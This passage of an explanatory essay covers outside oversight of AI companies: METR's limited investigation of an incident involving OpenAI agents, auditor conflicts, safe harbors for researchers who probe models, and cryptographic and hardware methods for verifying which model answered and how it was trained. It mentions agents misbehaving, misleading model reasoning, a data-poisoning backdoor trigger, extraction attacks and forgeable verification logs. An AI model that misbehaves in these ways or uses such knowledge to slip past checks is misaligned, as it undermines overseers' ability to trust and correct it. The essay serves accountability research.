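The breach of Hugging Face shows what a company may allow after a serious incident. METR published its findings as a "Brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Goyal and colleagues call it the only external investigation and summarise its terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions they had agreed with the company in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from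 their report.

Each of these terms limits what the investigation can show. Three people working for six days have 18 working days in total, which is little time to read long records of what many agents did. Fixed questions help them finish on time, but nobody may have thought to ask beforehand about the most important fact of an accident. If the investigators had found signs of an earlier incident on the third day, the agreement might not have allowed them to follow up.

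The ban on querying the main model probably mattered most. The records show only what the agents did on one occasion. To find out why, an investigator would want to put the model in a similar situation, safely sealed off, and change one thing at a time. If it misbehaved in 40 of 100 attempts, the misbehavior would be a recurring problem. If a small change in the instructions then cut that to 2 in 100, the original wording would be a likely cause. Without such tests, the investigators had to rely on the records and on the model's written reasoning, which can mislead.

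METR had already published a proposal in late July on what a thorough outside investigation should answer, what access it might need and how to share the findings, according to its *Updates*. But it could not compel OpenAI to follow it. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not even trigger California's reporting rule, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly and leaves out catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour during an evaluation. Nobody in the United States had the power over OpenAI that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, when it chooses its own questions and can issue subpoenas to get answers.

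OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate, since it could have refused. Their account was public within about two months of the disclosure. It is better evidence than the company's word alone, but the investigation can't rule out causes that its seven questions didn't cover.

### Money and friendships

Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely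 report a reading as within the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone.

OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors under the 2025 terms, though some declined. It said payment never depended on the results. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and desks. METR is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies and gifts from employees of the leading ones. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, METR uses large amounts of free model access from the companies, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. If a company withdrew that access, METR would have to pay for it or do less work.

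Commercial assessors have more obvious conflicts. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks like a contract job for OpenAI, which seems right because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for that work. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. One of Anthropic's evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic financially, but it has a business interest in Claude's reputation.

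Personal ties are harder to avoid. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. But the field is small, and the people who understand these models well enough to audit them have often worked or studied with the people who build them. Excluding all of them might leave no competent auditors. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and require assessors to disclose conflicts, which limits some ties without banning all friendships.

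METR appears willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it published a review which found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one. Outsiders can't see any criticisms that METR decided not to make, so they can't rule out that friendships sometimes soften its judgements.

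Gyges's other objections may be more serious. Gyges argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership, and six people at Anthropic are about a quarter of that number. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Bank supervisors, however, keep most of what they learn confidential, while METR publishes its conclusions. METR had earlier said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

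### Researchers without an invitation

Everyone else has to use the same products as ordinary customers, under the same terms of service. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its protective measures, but a researcher testing whether those measures work has to try to bypass them. The company can then close the researcher's account, which also ends any other studies that depend on it.

Some AI companies have banned people who tested their models, or threatened to cut off their access. In January 2024 the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus published examples of the image generator Midjourney producing near-copies of film scenes. Midjourney had banned Southen after he reported his first results, and banned him again when he opened a new account. In September 2024 OpenAI warned users that they could lose access to its reasoning models if they kept trying to make o1 reveal its hidden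 reasoning. Marco Figueroa, who ran Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for generative AI, received one of these warnings and said it hindered his safety work.

Terms of use can also stop others from reproducing a result. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI about their method for extracting training text and waited 90 days before publishing. Soon afterwards, users who asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, as the method required, were warned that they might be breaking the rules. OpenAI had good reason to block the method, since the extracted text included people's personal details, but sceptics could no longer confirm the finding on the public product.

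Some companies run access programmes for researchers. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 in API credits, a little more than the median cost of running one agent on eight of Princeton's benchmarks. Such programmes help students with no budget, but the researchers aren't independent, because the company picks the projects and participants may still have to follow its normal terms.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and report what they find responsibly. A company would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbor) and not to close their accounts for doing the research (a technical safe harbor). A university or another independent body could vouch for researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal to anyone it had banned, so that the company does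 not decide who counts as a genuine researcher. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the proposal, and OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the paper.

Researchers need both promises. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but testing whether a model is racially biased or copies artwork may not count as security research. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the copyright law against breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, partly because the harm they described came from the companies' control of accounts rather than from that law. Changing the law would therefore do little for researchers whose accounts a company can close.

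Distillers and other dishonest users would also claim a technical safe harbor. An outside body that checks people's identities would help, and it could limit the number of requests from each account. A limit of 20,000, for example, would be ample for most refusal tests, while a competitor that wanted 13 million exchanges would need 650 approved researchers. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research, but it protects researchers only at client companies that choose to adopt it.

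### A few insiders or many outsiders

Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a small number of embedded evaluators with deep access and a large number of outsiders who are more independent but see less. For faults that show up in a model's answers, numbers can make up for a lack of access. Suppose 200 outsiders each have a 2% chance of finding a particular fault. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

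1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If 200 outsiders work independently, they can together have a better chance of finding a fault than a single embedded team with a 60% chance, even if each outsider's chance is small. In practice, many outsiders try the same published tricks, so 200 people make fewer than 200 independent attempts. And if the fault shows only in the records of a training run, which outsiders can't see, none of them can find it, however many there are.

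Giving deep access to many groups would combine the advantages, but each group is another place secrets could leak from. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. A smaller organisation with less money for security might not have noticed the attacks.

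Companies could admit a few more embedded teams and rotate them, so that none becomes too comfortable and each can check its predecessor's work. Protecting outsiders from bans would cost much less, and it would help with a problem that embedded teams can't solve. Nobody else can settle a disagreement between METR and Anthropic about redacted evidence, but when an outsider reports a fault in a public product, thousands of people can try to reproduce it. People can already check findings about open-weight models in this way. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records that METR has assessed models from DeepSeek and Alibaba with no involvement from either company. Anyone who doubts the results can download the same weights.

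## Checking claims about a model without revealing it

Cryptographers want to let companies prove some claims about their closed models to outsiders while keeping the weights and data secret. Each claim has to be exact enough for a computer to check, such as "the model with this fingerprint produced this answer", which rules out vague claims like "our model is safe".

### Committing to a model

The fingerprint is usually a hash, a short string computed from a file of any size. The common hash function SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A company that publishes the hash of its weights therefore commits to them without revealing them.

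A plain hash can hide a model's billions of weights because nobody can guess them, but a short answer is easy to guess. If a company published the hash of "yes" or "no" as its answer to whether a benchmark was in its training data, anyone could hash both words and see which matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the answer before hashing it.

A company can also commit to a large file and later reveal only small parts of it. It cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the Merkle root, is left. To show that a piece belongs to a file of a million pieces, the company reveals that piece and about 20 hashes.

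Suppose a company publishes the hash of a new model. An auditor later hashes the weights on the company's test machine and gets the same result. The auditor then loads those weights, sends 1,000 dangerous requests, counts 990 refusals, and publishes the result with the hash. The next month, a customer asks the model a question and receives an answer with a proof that weights with that hash produced it. If the company has secretly switched to a cheaper model, it can't produce a valid proof for the published hash. If it has openly updated the model, the hash is new, and the customer can see that the audit covered an older version.

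The auditor has to calculate the hash themselves, on the machine that runs the test, because a hash supplied by the company wouldn't prove which model is running. The hash covers only the data it was calculated from, so if the 99% depended on a filter or hidden instructions, the company must commit to those too. Companies often serve a model in several number formats, each with its own hash, so the auditor would have to test every version or show that the differences don't affect the result.

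The proof that comes with the answer is the hard part of this example. It is needed because a company could publish the hash of one model and serve another. An embedded evaluator with the weights could rerun the request and compare the answers, allowing for rounding errors that change some words. Customers of a closed model can't do this because they don't have the weights, the hidden instructions or the random seed, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. They need either a cryptographic proof or a chip they trust.

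### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To prove that a model it has committed to produced an answer, the company runs the model, records every intermediate number and commits to the record. It then proves that each number follows from the ones before it. The verifier receives the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof, but not the weights.

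Random checks make the proof much cheaper to verify than the original calculation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C, where each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Recalculating C takes about 69 billion multiplications. Instead, the verifier can pick a column of random numbers, r, and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 50 million multiplications. With arithmetic modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong C has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. In this simple version, the verifier needs to see A and B. Zero-knowledge systems apply the same idea to committed numbers and disguise whatever they reveal. They usually derive the random numbers by hashing the company's commitments, so the company can't choose them to its advantage and the verifier doesn't have to be online.

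*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) introduced ZkAudit, which applies such proofs to training as well as to finished models. The company publishes hashes of its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then send a function to run on the data and weights, such as a search for a certain document, and receive the result with a proof. The auditor learns the model's architecture but not its weights or data. The proof of training does not protect against malicious documents in the data, because it shows only that the company trained on that data correctly.

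Until recently, language models were too big for zero-knowledge proofs. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, according to measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *ZKTorch* (2025) covered more model designs but no larger language models. As late as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called these proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights.

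That judgement held for about seven months, until Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve in November. The company built FlashProve with academic collaborators and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

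FlashProve still uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so proving every answer would be impractical, but a company could cheaply prove a random sample. At $2 per chip-hour, 300 proofs of 1,024 tokens each would take one chip about 47 minutes and cost $1.55. If the company secretly served another model for 1% of requests, and every such answer failed the check, 300 random proofs would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

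Real substitutions would be harder to catch. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, a paper on a rival system, that FlashProve by default checks just one token per proof, the model's top choice after a given text. A cheaper model often makes the same choice. If it did so 80% of the time, 300 proofs would have only a 45% chance of exposing the company. Raising that to 95% would take about 1,500 proofs, which would still cost less than $8 in computing.

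A more serious difficulty is that these proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove the computations of a whole-number copy of the model. FlashProve's copy ranked a different token first than the 16-bit original did at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If a company served the original but used the copy for the proofs, about 20 of 300 honest answers would fail the check, and a few dishonest ones could go unnoticed among them. The company would therefore have to serve the copy to its customers. It would also have to stop choosing tokens at random, as chatbots normally do, or accept a looser check, because FlashProve doesn't verify random choices.

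### Two other ways to prove an answer

The proof produced by Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which costs about 6.4 cents. The whole-number version of the model scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. Some providers might accept that loss, but the whole-number version also picked a different top token at 13.7% of positions.

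Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so the system suits open-weight models. Anyone can download the official weights, calculate the Merkle root and check a host's proofs against it. This is useful, given how many hosts Gao and colleagues found serving something other than the weights Meta had released.

Song takes the opposite approach and leaves the company's normal software alone. FlashProve-Next records the model's ordinary calculation and proves only randomly chosen pieces, each within a margin for rounding. If a fraction σ of the computing was wrong, the chance that k random pieces all look right is

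chance of escape = (1 − σ)ᵏ

For σ = 0.5 and k = 105, the chance that a false proof passes is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. It has to be this small because a cheating company could privately generate proofs until one passed, and Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts.

At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computing for every answer and still pass the check. Song argues that realistic cheats, such as switching to a cheaper model, invalidate nearly all of the calculation and would be caught. Lowering the limit on skipped computing from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. The main full test used a model with 0.6 billion weights. The mathematical argument that the latest version hides the weights is unfinished.

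| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | 0.2 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds, spot checks only | 8 MB | 0.01 seconds | Intended, argument unfinished |

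The systems prove different things and were tested on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable. FlashProve's nine seconds is an average per request. It handles 24 requests at once, and each batch takes nearly four minutes.

### Chips that vouch for a program

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's public records.

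*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses this for safety tests. The company supplies the model's weights and the auditor supplies the test questions, both encrypted. The sealed program decrypts them, runs the test and deletes them. The public receives the score and a signed statement of which model, questions and scoring program produced it. Neither side sees what the other supplied, so the company can't train its next model on the questions.

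The model runs in its normal number format, and sealing usually slows a large language model on one H100 by less than a tenth, whereas FlashProve's slowdown is a factor of 70 or more. Model size is a bigger problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current systems are generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes and have to be spread over many chips.

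The verifier also has to trust the chip's maker, its handling of the secret keys, and the physical security of the machine. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In October 2025, university researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000, connected between a server's processor and its memory, to extract the keys Intel's chips use to sign attestations. That risk may be acceptable to a cloud customer worried about remote hackers, but in an audit, the party being checked has physical access to the machine.

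Auditors could reduce the risk by putting the machine in a tamper-evident case or keeping it on their own premises, but the company would then worry about the security of its weights. A government that suspects a foreign chip maker of cooperating with a rival state would need more than a case. Some researchers at the workshop proposed outside sensors that measure power use, though these give only a coarse picture of what a data centre is doing.

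### Proving how a company trained a model

Claims about training are much harder to prove, since a run lasts months and each step depends on the one before. The oldest practical idea is to log the run and repeat parts of it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that the developer save checkpoints and commit to them, along with the data used between them, in a hash tree. A verifier then repeats a few stretches between checkpoints, much as outsiders can with Olmo 3, but receives only the checkpoints and data for those stretches.

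Checking 20 random 1,000-step stretches of Olmo 3 32B's training run, out of about 690, would cost $46,000 at about $2,300 each. If a company's data were secret, a check like this would also expose about 3% of it. The verifier would have an 88% chance of catching a company that had lied about a tenth of the stretches, but a 3% chance if it had lied about only one. Partial checks are therefore likely to expose a largely invented training history but would probably miss a small secret addition, such as the 250 or so documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a hidden trigger.

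The margin allowed for rounding can also conceal both small additions and larger frauds. In proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021, the verifier repeats a stretch of training and accepts it if the result is close enough to the logged one. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) observed that no known method of choosing which stretches to check had a formal security guarantee. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers have since constructed false logs that pass the check and take less computation to produce than honest training. A forger can invent checkpoints and adjust the data until every step falls within the margin.

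*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two ways to make a training log harder to forge. First, the developer commits to the random seed in advance, so it can't pick a starting point to fit an invented history. Second, the verifier checks whether the model does unusually well on text it has supposedly just seen, as models briefly do. If the log lists a document just before a checkpoint and the checkpoint shows no such improvement, the developer probably didn't train on it. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

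*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the margin altogether. The developer calculates with more digits than needed and rounds after each operation. When a number falls almost halfway between two rounded values, the developer logs whether it was rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds it the same way. With this method, training could be repeated exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. "Optimistic" means that people accept the developer's claim unless an auditor repeats the run and objects. The largest language model tested had only 117 million weights. Repeating a $225 million run in full would cost the auditor at least another $225 million.

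Recent work tries to reduce how much computation must be repeated. *SciCheck* commits to all the checkpoints of one pass through the data with a single Merkle root and keeps only the stretches the verifier later selects. *Training Witnesses* (2026) takes quick fingerprints at every step and aims to prove that a company did not use certain data, which older statistical methods couldn't show. A publisher in a copyright dispute would want this kind of evidence.

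Zero-knowledge proofs of training now cover larger models, but only small parts of their training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles models with up to 13 billion weights and takes about 131 seconds to prove the largest model's calculations for one 512-token sample. At that rate, proving 5.5 trillion tokens one sample after another would take over 40,000 years, so a verifier would again have to rely on random samples. Light fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added weights, is easier to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 to 31 seconds per step, so a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four days to prove on one machine. The finished proof is 4.1 MB, and a laptop can check it in under a fifth of a second.

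### What a valid proof can leave out

A proof might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a committed model refused 990 of 1,000 committed requests. If the requests were easy, the test would be bad even though the proof was valid. Someone outside the company therefore has to see the requests and judge them.

Proofs about data have a similar gap. A company could prove that it trained a model on exactly the files that match a certain hash and then describe those files misleadingly. A search of the committed data for a benchmark's questions would miss paraphrases unless the auditor's program looked for them. If a company fine-tunes a model that has already seen the benchmark, a proof covering only the fine-tuning data will be valid but won't reveal the earlier exposure. A proof about one model also doesn't show that the company has no others.

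The software can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used a proof assistant called Lean to check the mathematics behind FlashProve, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A mistake in the program that checks proofs could cause it to accept a false proof, while a mistake in the program that makes them is mainly a risk to the company, since it could leak the weights.

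### Should anyone rely on these methods soon?

The strongest reason for optimism is the speed of progress. In 2024, as Solberg notes, zkLLM could handle language models with up to 13 billion weights. About two years later, FlashProve handled one with 400 billion. The computing is already affordable if people check only a sample of answers. AI companies also have reasons to want the technology. It could reveal an employee or intruder tampering with a model on the company's servers, and it lets a company prove something to a hostile government or competitor without handing over the weights, which human inspection can't quite match.

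But the published results for FlashProve cover an open model and requests of 1,024 tokens, while the agent tasks described earlier can involve millions. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and a company would have to change how it serves its models for the proofs to be very useful. Attested hardware needs fewer changes, but it requires the most trust when the company physically controls the hardware. Proofs about training are less developed, because the practical ones check only samples and can miss tiny but dangerous changes.

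For now, the methods look most useful for narrow tasks. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits and methods that need less computation for continuous checking, which fits the computing requirements above. Hosts of open-weight models could start with a method like Sable, since they have no weights to hide. Auditors could run private test questions on sealed hardware that they have inspected.

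Hash commitments can already be used. Hashing even a very large model takes minutes, and an auditor's report that includes the hash ties its findings to one exact set of weights. The European Commission, which can demand a company's weights, could hash them during one investigation and compare the result with the hash of the weights it finds on the company's servers in the next. Customers would still have to trust the company about which model answers them.
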